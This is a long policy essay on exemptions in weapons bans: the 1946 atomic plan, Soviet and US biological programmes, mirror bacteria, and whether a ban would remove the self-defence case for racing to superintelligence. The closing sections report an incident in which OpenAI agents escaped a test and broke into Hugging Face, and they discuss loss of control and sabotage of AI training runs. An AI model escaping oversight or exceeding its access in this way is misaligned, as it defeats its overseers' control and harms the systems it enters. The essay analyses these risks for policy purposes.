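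The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would carry out all the dangerous work. It would own the world's uranium mines, enrich the uranium and run the reactors that produce plutonium. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. Eventually they could also run power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it hard to use in a bomb.

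A country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules whatever its purpose. As Barnard and colleagues put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". This avoids the central weakness of the biological ban. The rule was workable in theory because every known route to a bomb began with uranium, and rich deposits existed in relatively few places.

The authority would also have had a monopoly on research into atomic explosives. Barnard and colleagues thought it would be dangerous to ban this research everywhere, because so little was known about what such weapons might become. If somebody learned to make a bomb from a different material, the authority had to be the first to know, so that it could extend the controls. It would also need this knowledge to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as the science changed.

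Perhaps the strongest argument for threat research under a mutual ban is that somebody has to know what cheating would look like. But once everyone has given up a weapon, a national laboratory can hardly justify inventing new versions of it to prepare for a rival's. A single laboratory that answers to every country in the ban would cause less alarm than a dozen national ones. However, its staff would come from many countries, including rivals, and any of them could take home what they had learned.

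Some of the technical assumptions were too hopeful. Barnard and colleagues believed that treated plutonium would be useless for a bomb without a major effort to purify it, but physicists have since concluded that even plutonium from ordinary power stations can be used in one. Barnard and colleagues were right to warn that the dividing line would move.

They also admitted that the authority couldn't defend its plants against the country they stood in. They proposed spreading the plants across several countries, so that if one seized the plants on its territory, others could respond by seizing theirs. This might deter a seizure, but it would put every host within reach of a bomb, and countries without a plant would have no such protection. In a crisis, each host might also decide to seize its plants before its rivals did, the same danger that arises when rivals hedge.

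The plan was never tried. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations later in 1946, and the Soviet Union blocked it. Even the original would have let the United States keep making bombs for a period it had not yet decided, while other countries were supposed to give up the means of making their own. Soviet leaders would have had to trust a rival throughout the transition, as Gorbachev would have had to forty years later.

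### How the four compare

The ratings in the table are judgements about how each exemption is written. "Room for breakout" means how close a state could get to the banned capability while staying within the rules. The chemical rules rate best overall, largely because nerve agents don't multiply and a tonne of them is easy to tell from a gram. A ban on something that can be copied or grown would need to borrow from the other models. The 1946 plan would probably have reassured rivals the most, but only if they had trusted the agency enough to create it.

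| Exemption | Protection allowed | Ease of checking | Room for breakout | Effect on rivals' fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (biological weapons) | High: any work with a protective justification | Low: no inspectors, and purpose is invisible | Large: a small permitted stock can grow quickly | Poor: secret defensive work looks like a weapons programme |
| Quantity, place and declaration (chemical weapons) | Fairly high: enough to test masks and treatments | High at declared sites, low at hidden ones | Small: at most a tonne, though the know-how remains | Good: rivals know what to expect and where |
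| Activity and user (hacking tools) | High: free exchange with people who repair flaws | Medium for who the customer is, low for what the customer does | Very large: governments may build what they like | Slight: the rules restrict sales, not arsenals |
| Shared monopoly (1946 atomic plan) | Low for states: the agency does the dangerous research | High in theory: any national mine or enrichment plant is a violation | Medium: a host could seize the agency's plants | Potentially very good, but poor during the transition |

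## What happened when states used the exemption for biological defence?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders secretly approved a massive expansion of their germ weapons programme. The programme ran for another twenty years, much of it inside institutes that were supposed to be doing civilian research. The United States did give up its germ weapons, but in the late 1990s it began secret research on biological threats that some lawyers thought the convention prohibited. Officials of both countries have called this work defensive.

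### A weapons programme under civilian ministries

Britain's first draft of the convention banned research as well as development and provided for inspections. The Soviet Union and the United States removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, as Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet government could therefore expand its programme knowing that inspectors had no right to examine it.

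The Soviet army had its own laboratories. Other institutes belonged to the ministries of health and agriculture, or to a new organisation called Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian drug company. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. The programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the history Leitenberg wrote with the biologist Raymond Zilinskas.

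Civilian work made good cover because a country needs vaccine plants and veterinary institutes anyway, and they use much of the same equipment as weapons plants. At least seven or eight of the Soviet plants were meant to start making germ weapons if the government expected a major war, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of the order. A plant on standby need not hold any germs, so an inspector who checked only whether stocks were too large for peaceful use might have found nothing wrong.

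In 1979 an anthrax epidemic broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn the scale of the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

Kremlin documents that Hoffman published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show how hard it was for the Soviet government to stop lying. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about never having biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet his American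 counterpart with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories, but talks on how to do this lasted until 1996 and failed. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

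### What Moscow believed about Washington

Soviet leaders had some reason to think the Americans were cheating. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

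Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought that a lie intended to mislead Soviet scientists might have contributed to the largest germ weapons programme in history. If the lie did produce the programme, it would be a remarkable case of the security dilemma. They wrote in their 2012 book that the lie could have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the book, says more cautiously that the lie may have reinforced a belief that Soviet leaders already held.

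Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the lie had not affected the decision to break the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and senior weapons scientists. Both views could be right, since the Soviet Union might have cheated anyway but made more anthrax because it believed the Americans were making it too.

The available documents can't settle the question. Communist Party Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which came to light in 2006, never mention the American messages, but the leaders had made their decision by the end of 1971. The records of that decision are still secret.

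The evidence for other motives is better. The Soviet programme began in 1928, long before the United States had one. In August 1967 a top secret decree reviewed what Soviet leaders saw as an extensive American programme and called for corresponding preparations. The American programme was in fact extensive at that time. But the historian Raymond Garthoff, who discovered the decree, could find only a reference to it in an index.

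Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West's. It was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades supported the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov got the money by warning that the American military would use genetic engineering to make new germs. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists that he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had been the most influential person in winning support for the programme. If this account is right, the argument that the Americans would build such weapons if the Soviets didn't was partly a way to raise money.

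Even a sincere fear of the United States would not have justified the programme. Soviet bombers could not have delivered the weapons to the United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The weapons couldn't deter anybody either, because the Soviet government denied having them. It had also helped to take inspections out of the treaty, so it had weak grounds for complaining that it couldn't check on the Americans.

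Soviet intelligence never found a place where the Americans might have been making germ weapons after 1971. Each year without such a discovery should have reassured Soviet leaders a little more, but their own programme kept growing.

### Three secret projects

For two decades after the convention took effect, the United States was fairly open about its biological defence work. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, issued guidelines that allowed studies of the country's vulnerability and work on equipment such as masks, filters and detectors. They did not authorise creating new germs or new ways of turning germs into weapons. In the late 1990s, as officials grew more worried about terrorism, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret studies that went beyond the guidelines, and did not tell Congress about them.

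Jonathan Tucker, an American expert on biological and chemical weapons, gives this account in a 2004 article reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006). The *New York Times* had revealed three of the projects on 4 September 2001:

| Project | Who ran it | What it was meant to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Whether the American anthrax vaccine worked against a modified strain that Russian scientists had developed |
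| Clear Vision | Battelle, a contractor, for the CIA | How well a Soviet-designed bomblet would spread germs |
| Bacchus | Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Whether someone could set up a germ factory with equipment anybody can buy, tested with a harmless substitute |

The Bush administration argued that all three projects were lawful because their purpose was defensive. That argument is reasonable for Jefferson and Bacchus, because Article I allows germs for protective purposes, such as testing a vaccine.

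The exemption is a weaker defence of Clear Vision. The second half of Article I bans weapons and equipment designed to use germs for hostile purposes, with no exception for protective work. Several international lawyers argued that the drafters made this part unconditional on purpose, because otherwise a state could collect every component of a weapon and say it was studying them, and nobody could judge whether it was cheating. The administration could answer that its copy was designed for a test chamber, not for war. But the original bomblet was designed for war, and the same answer would justify building any number of copies.

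The projects also differ on the necessity condition. Jefferson addressed a narrow question about a strain that already existed, and the answer bore directly on a vaccine that American soldiers were receiving. Asking Russia for a sample would have been less alarming, but Russia refused to share one. Bacchus is harder to judge because, although it created no weapon, proof that a cheap germ factory works is useful to terrorists as well as to the people trying to stop them.

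Other governments objected to the secrecy as much as to the research. The United States had presented its yearly declarations under the convention as a model for other countries, but had left all three projects out of them. Tucker points out that if Iran had done the same work in secret, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of violating the convention.

In the summer of 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits to the convention. According to Tucker, one of the administration's reasons was that visits to American laboratories might expose secret threat research. So the exemption for defence helped defeat visits that might have shown whether other countries were abusing it.

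### Does threat research provoke what it fears?

Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001, and spending on biological defence then rose enormously. In 2004 President Bush ordered a national assessment of new biological threats every two years, and the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre in Maryland whose work included laboratory studies of what terrorists might do.

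That year Leitenberg published the article *Biodefense Crossing the Line* with James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Richard Spertzel, a former UN weapons inspector in Iraq. They thought that some of the centre's planned work might amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other governments would certainly see it that way.

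Colonel Gerald Parker, an official responsible for the programme, had said the centre would not make germs more dangerous just to explore possibilities. It might study a more dangerous germ if it had validated information that somebody else had already made one. This is a good rule, and Project Jefferson would have met it. But foreign governments can't see the secret intelligence that is supposed to trigger the research, so Tucker doubted the rule would reassure them.

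Tucker made three other objections. Scientists who try to imagine an enemy's weapon tend to assume that the enemy would solve problems as they would, so they may prepare for the wrong attack. The research could leak, most likely through a trusted insider. And the more dangerous the results, the more secrecy a laboratory needs, which makes outsiders more suspicious. Tucker feared a vicious circle in which other countries would start similar programmes, some of which would drift into making weapons.

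James Petro and Seth Carus defended the research in *Biological Threat Characterization Research* (2005). They argued that without laboratory work, a government planning its defences must guess what an attacker could do, and may spend its money on the wrong vaccines and detectors. They thought careful oversight could deal with the legal and safety problems. In terms of the expected-harm test, they believed the research prevents much harm and provokes little cheating, while its critics believed the reverse.

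The record supports the critics most strongly on leaks. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the old American programme, and that the Soviet Union had apparently copied American munitions from published reports. Those reports came from an offensive programme, but good threat research would be just as useful to a foreign weapons designer. The FBI also concluded in 2008 that an insider, an army biological defence scientist, had sent the anthrax letters, though he died before any trial.

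The claim that threat research provokes other states is much harder to prove. Nobody has publicly identified a country that started a weapons programme because of the projects revealed in 2001. But the Soviet programme stayed mostly hidden for well over a decade after the convention took effect, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Accusations are also weak evidence, because a government may say it is alarmed when it isn't. Starting in 1949, the Soviet Union spent decades falsely accusing the United States of using germ weapons.

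Outsiders can't check Petro and Carus's argument any better, because an unknown number of the studies are classified. To show that the research was necessary, a government would need to point to a vaccine or detector that it changed because of the findings. It could often do this without revealing how to make the weapon.

### Marking one's own work

CISSM's *Ensuring Compliance With the Biological Weapons Convention* (2009) reports on a meeting in Washington where experts from five countries compared how their governments checked that their own defence work was legal. Some people held that almost anything done with defensive intent was allowed, while others thought this view would weaken the convention.

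In Canada, three outside experts with security clearances examined the whole programme every year, including the secret parts, and published a report on the parts that were not secret. The German armed forces did no secret biological research. British scientists mostly asked an adviser in their own laboratory if they were unsure. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security had to approve each of its projects before it began, while Pentagon projects went ahead unless somebody stopped them. The American intelligence agencies, which had run two of the three projects revealed in 2001, were still working out a system.

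The German approach is probably the most reassuring to other countries, but Germany had only 15 to 20 projects a year and could do without any that looked risky. Canada's approach is easier for a bigger programme to copy, but it still depends on foreigners trusting three Canadians. Tucker's suggestion of doing threat research jointly with other countries would reassure them more. He also wanted the United States to declare all its projects, including the secret ones, and leave out only the details that would help someone build a weapon.

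More governments now file the yearly declarations. A record 113 did so in 2024, and 108 had done so by 12 September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The convention then had 189 parties, so about two in five had not filed. The declarations cover defence programmes, laboratories, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks of disease and past weapons work. But *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures* (2024) lists doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, and notes that hardly anyone analyses them. The support unit has four staff positions for the whole convention. A government that is prepared to cheat is unlikely to worry about making a false declaration, as the Soviet Union's denials showed.

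### Five days left

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, which put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. Its last scheduled session is in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026. By the end of the previous session, in August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of its report's text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But every party has to accept the whole report, and if one refuses, none of them is bound by what it agreed earlier. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

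Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections in recent sessions. In December 2025, Russia's procedural complaints ended the parties' annual meeting on the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The US position has been unclear. In September 2025, President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) saw this as an unexpected opening. But in August 2026, American diplomats questioned the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). China says it wants a binding protocol with effective verification.

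Even if the delegates succeed in December, there would be no inspections. The draft proposes another working group to discuss verification, and the delegates have not agreed whether anything that group produces could be binding. The report would then go to a conference of all the parties in 2027. An AI system might help spot suspicious patterns in the declarations, but governments would be asked to trust a system whose reasoning they often couldn't follow, and it could only use the information they chose to provide.

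### Defences against something nobody has made

Threat research usually starts from a weapon that somebody has or might have, but mirror bacteria don't exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each molecule, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

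In the December 2024 *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, 38 scientists warned against creating a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists, some of whom had once hoped to make mirror cells themselves, thought that making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe.

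A government could hardly justify making mirror bacteria as self-defence, because having its own would not protect it against anyone else's, and it couldn't release them against an enemy without endangering its own people. The convention already forbids making them as weapons, because Article I applies to germs whatever their origin. However, a laboratory that made them out of curiosity, or to test a drug, could say that its purpose was peaceful. A ban would therefore have to forbid making them for any purpose, as the 1946 plan did for uranium mining.

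Countermeasures are harder to rule out, because somebody might ignore a ban and new drugs take years to develop, so there is a case for starting now. Much of the work doesn't need the organism. A drug should affect a mirror bacterium exactly as the drug's mirror image affects an ordinary one, so chemists can make the mirror image of a drug and try it on a harmless ordinary bacterium. Such tests can't show how an infection would develop in a patient, and no drug would protect forests or wild animals. Only a real mirror bacterium could answer some of these questions, but making one would create the danger the research was meant to prevent, whereas the Russian strain in Project Jefferson already existed.

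Scientists have disagreed more about the tools. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and since then, they have debated how far short of a living cell research should stop. Much of the argument is about the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins cheaply, and these might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But building one would also be one of the biggest steps towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop before that step. Others, including some who work on mirror molecules, think it would be wrong to give up real medical benefits because of a distant danger.

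Researchers working on countermeasures would also benefit from a mirror ribosome, which would give them plenty of material for their tests. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without one, slowly and at some expense. As long as the slower method can supply what researchers need for these tests, defence is not a good enough reason to build the ribosome.

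## Would a ban on superintelligence remove the self-defence case for building it?

If the United States and China both obeyed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, neither could say that it had to build one before the other did, which is the main self-defence argument for building it. That argument is also weaker than it was for the atomic bomb. Unlike a bomb, a superintelligence could have aims of its own, and nobody has yet shown how to keep one under control, so it might harm the country that built it as badly as the rival.

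### Racing, or slowing down if others do

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as the most capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as an early sign that Americans had begun to think of AI as a race. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argued that the country that had superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't", so the United States had to get there first.

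The companies' version of the argument is more cautious. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He had become more worried because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

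Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would halt development. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as an employee. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

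Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed down more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create "significant national security risk". So the companies would slow down a little on their own, but would go much further only if China slowed down too.

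David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down at once without waiting for the government. The dare has some force, because a company that thinks its own product might cause a catastrophe has a reason to slow down whatever its competitors do. The companies can reply that a less careful firm would take their place. But Congress could restrain every American company at once, which would be less harmful than building first to beat an American competitor. Congress may have to act because it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would let the companies coordinate a slowdown themselves, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The self-defence argument therefore depends mainly on foreign rivals, whom Congress can't restrain.

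### Is China a threat?

Rendall and his colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Its public statements and behaviour do not suggest that it is, and neither China nor the United States has surrounded its work with the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. The United States has even let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to China. Rendall and his colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who concludes that American sources have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence.

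However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Public behaviour is also a poor guide to secret plans, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Premise 1 of the self-defence argument requires only that a rival may acquire the capability, which seems true of China.

Premise 2, that the rival would then threaten grave and wrongful harm, is more doubtful. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that Amodei asserts this danger without demonstrating it. A slightly better model would not obviously lead to military domination, because factories, energy and allies matter too. Nobody can yet test whether nuclear deterrence would work against a country with superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even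 from such an enemy, in which case a country that came second could still deter an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, or make a missile shield good enough to stop any retaliation.

If the threat is real, however, both countries face it. In 2024 Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read that could make the same five-step argument with the United States as the rival.

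### What would slowing down cost?

Premise 3 is that building is necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) examines the common belief that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would carry on at the same speed and overtake them.

Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, or perhaps nine counting unreleased American models. The leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. According to the think tank IFP, Chinese companies close about half of that gap by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. They also benefit from published research, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper after a few months.

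If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that delaying the release of new models might widen it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion based on an estimate that the United States has nine times China's computing power.

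These estimates are based on little evidence, especially about how much distillation helps. But if they are roughly right, American companies that race to stay ahead of China are also helping it keep up. That makes it hard to call racing at full speed necessary. It does not show that the United States could stop altogether while China continued, because China would eventually take the lead.

### Who would a superintelligence defend?

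In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the more basic objection that a superintelligence able to overwhelm China's armed forces could also overwhelm America's if it escaped control. They assume, for the sake of argument, that supporters of a race are right that superintelligence would overwhelm a great power's armed forces and that governments know this.

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would itself make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would see the danger coming and either catch up or intervene. One country could get far enough ahead only if its systems improved very suddenly, and engineers would then have the least time to work out how to control them. The sudden improvement that strengthens the case for racing therefore also makes the race more dangerous. Even if the engineers succeeded, the few people commanding the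 system could use it to overthrow their own government.

A government that builds superintelligence under these conditions is like a woman who can stop an intruder only by setting fire to her house while she and her children are inside. The fire may well stop him, but it could also kill them.

Those who favour building reply that a careful leader could keep control. Aschenbrenner thought that a comfortable lead would let the United States spend some of its time on safety and then negotiate rules for everyone from a position of strength. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to do what its makers intend) could greatly reduce the danger. He says taking that extra time made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. The reply has some merit, because nobody has proved that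 control is impossible, and a builder who takes time is surely safer than one who doesn't.

A rival may not tolerate a comfortable lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China expected to lose, it might attack American data centres before the work was finished. It would have less reason to attack if it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare. The project would be difficult to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres and thousands of tons of equipment, and the construction would be visible by satellite.

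Rendall and colleagues also ask what the leading country would do after winning. Aschenbrenner's plan seems to require the United States either to frighten China into accepting its rules or to disarm it by force. The plan also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety.

The break-in at Hugging Face is further evidence against relying on a careful leader. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If companies with large safety teams can't fully control today's agents, they are not ready to control something far more capable, although developers in a slower programme might learn to.

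### A risk that bystanders never accepted

*The Manhattan Trap* includes an example in which a government would still choose to build superintelligence. The United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese domination as no better than losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10 per cent is the lower risk.

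People in Brazil would see this differently. Suppose a Chinese system would carry the same 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. If the United States holds back, Brazilians face a 2 per cent chance of extinction, which is 10 per cent of the 20 per cent chance that China builds a system. If the United States builds, they face at least a 10 per cent chance. The extra eight percentage points amount to about 640 million deaths on average, out of the world's eight billion people, and nearly all of the dead would be bystanders. In return, the United States avoids an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. Domination might be terrible for Brazilians too, but they could survive it and perhaps one day reverse it. It is very hard to see how wide proportionality, the limit on harm to bystanders, could permit this.

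In the 1940s scientists worried briefly that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the real risk below that. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that in a survey of over 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. A 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. People in other countries have no vote on an American programme, and 64 per cent of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, according to polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

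A careful state could answer that it is protecting Brazilians too, because a reckless rival would otherwise build a more dangerous system. Suppose the rival is certain, unless stopped, to build a system with a 30 per cent risk of extinction. If the careful state first built one with a 10 per cent risk and used it to stop the rival, it would cut everyone's risk by two thirds, and the bystanders might want it to do so.

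The argument depends on both assumptions. If the careful state can't stop the rival, there will be two dangerous systems, with a combined risk of 37 per cent. If the chance that the rival builds is less than one in three, holding back is safer, because 30 per cent of one third is 10 per cent. Even an imperfect ban would therefore defeat this argument if it kept the rival's chance of building below a third.

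### When a pause serves both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models when two countries would accept a moratorium out of self-interest. Each country either races or pauses. Pausing makes a country less likely to win, but a win by a country that raced carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both, while a win by a country that paused carries none. Winning without a catastrophe scores 1, losing without one scores 1 − W, and a catastrophe scores −C. W is the size of the winner's advantage, so if the winner takes everything, W is 1 and the loser gets nothing.

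A country does better to pause, provided that its rival pauses too, if

C ≥ W × L × (1 − e^(−B)) / 0.15 − 1

Here L is its chance of losing if both pause, and B is the advantage it would gain by racing. B is smaller when nobody knows how much work superintelligence will take, because racing is then less likely to decide the result. A similar formula gives the threshold when the rival races. The table shows how large C must be in several cases. The uncertainty is 0.1 on the model's scale, except in the second row, where it is 0.2.

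| Country's position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal chances, smaller advantage for the winner (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, two equal countries will race if C is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same (an assurance game). If the countries are unequal and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader will pause but its rival will race, hoping to overtake it.

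A threshold of 1.6 is low for an outcome that could include human extinction. It means only that the gap in value between a safe defeat and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between a safe victory and a safe defeat. But governments act on what they believe, and the paper acknowledges that there seems to be limited room for a moratorium now. It cites growing alarm among scientists, voters and officials since 2023 as a sign that this may change. The model also simplifies a good deal by including only two countries, letting them choose only once, and assuming that pausing removes the danger completely.

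The "pause" in this model is temporary, since one of the countries still wins in the end. It resembles the ban proposed in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which would last until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and the public supports it. Under such a ban, a country that expected to come second could still say it had to build to avoid being dominated later. The leader could weaken that excuse by promising to share the benefits, which would reduce W. A permanent ban would remove the excuse, because no country would win.

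If a party cheats anyway, or a country outside the ban starts to build a superintelligence, building a second one would be a poor response. A stock of poison gas can deter a gas attack, but a second superintelligence would add its own risk of escape. It might also arrive too late, if the first gave its owner a decisive advantage. Stopping the rival's project before it succeeds would make more sense.

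### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues think that great powers will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. They argue that the rival will either lose control of its system or keep control of it, and that both outcomes threaten other countries' survival. The expectation of sabotage should therefore discourage anyone from starting such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

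A government would begin by spying on the rival's laboratory. It could then secretly interfere with a model's training, so that the model performed badly and nobody knew why. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. As a last resort it could fire missiles at the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to tell one another in advance how they would respond, to build data centres far from cities, and not to bury them out of reach. They compare leaving data centres exposed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable.

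Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threatening such sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the aggressor is the state trying to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage can be a proportionate way to stop it.

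Rehman's description of sabotage as unilateral and coercive seems accurate, but an act can be both and still be self-defence, as when a woman breaks an attacker's arm. The case for calling sabotage self-defence is in some ways stronger than the usual case for preventive war, because a government building a superintelligence it may not be able to control already puts everyone at risk, even if it doesn't want to attack anyone.

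Sabotage must still be necessary and proportionate. Spoiling a training run harms hardly anyone, while a missile strike would kill technicians and might start a nuclear war. A missile strike would also be hard to defend legally, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and writing software isn't one. Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few governments yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect this to change.

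Rehman and colleagues also raise two practical problems. A government with poor intelligence might attack too early, or attack a harmless project. And the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race would carry the risk of mistaken attacks, and that sabotage would at least slow a determined rival and make its work more expensive. They are probably right that a race is dangerous even without their proposal, but a false alarm is more likely to end in an attack if both sides have prepared to attack data centres.

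A saboteur that is building a superintelligence too can't easily claim to be saving the world from a danger it is itself creating, and may just be protecting its lead.

### Would a ban justify the saboteur?

A mutual ban would remove that difficulty, since the saboteur would have given up the same technology. It would also strengthen the case because the parties would have agreed where the forbidden work begins, so a government that crossed the line could not say it had received no warning. That government would also have broken a promise the others relied on, which makes it easier to hold liable. The parties could agree on the response beforehand too. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest joint off-switches, which would make stopping a project neither unilateral nor a surprise.

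However, a ban would also make sabotage necessary less often. A party that suspected cheating could demand an explanation or an inspection, and would have to do so first if there was time. If it secretly damaged a project that turned out to be lawful, it would give every other party a reason to distrust the ban. Some sabotage that might be justified in an unrestrained race would therefore be wrong under a working ban.

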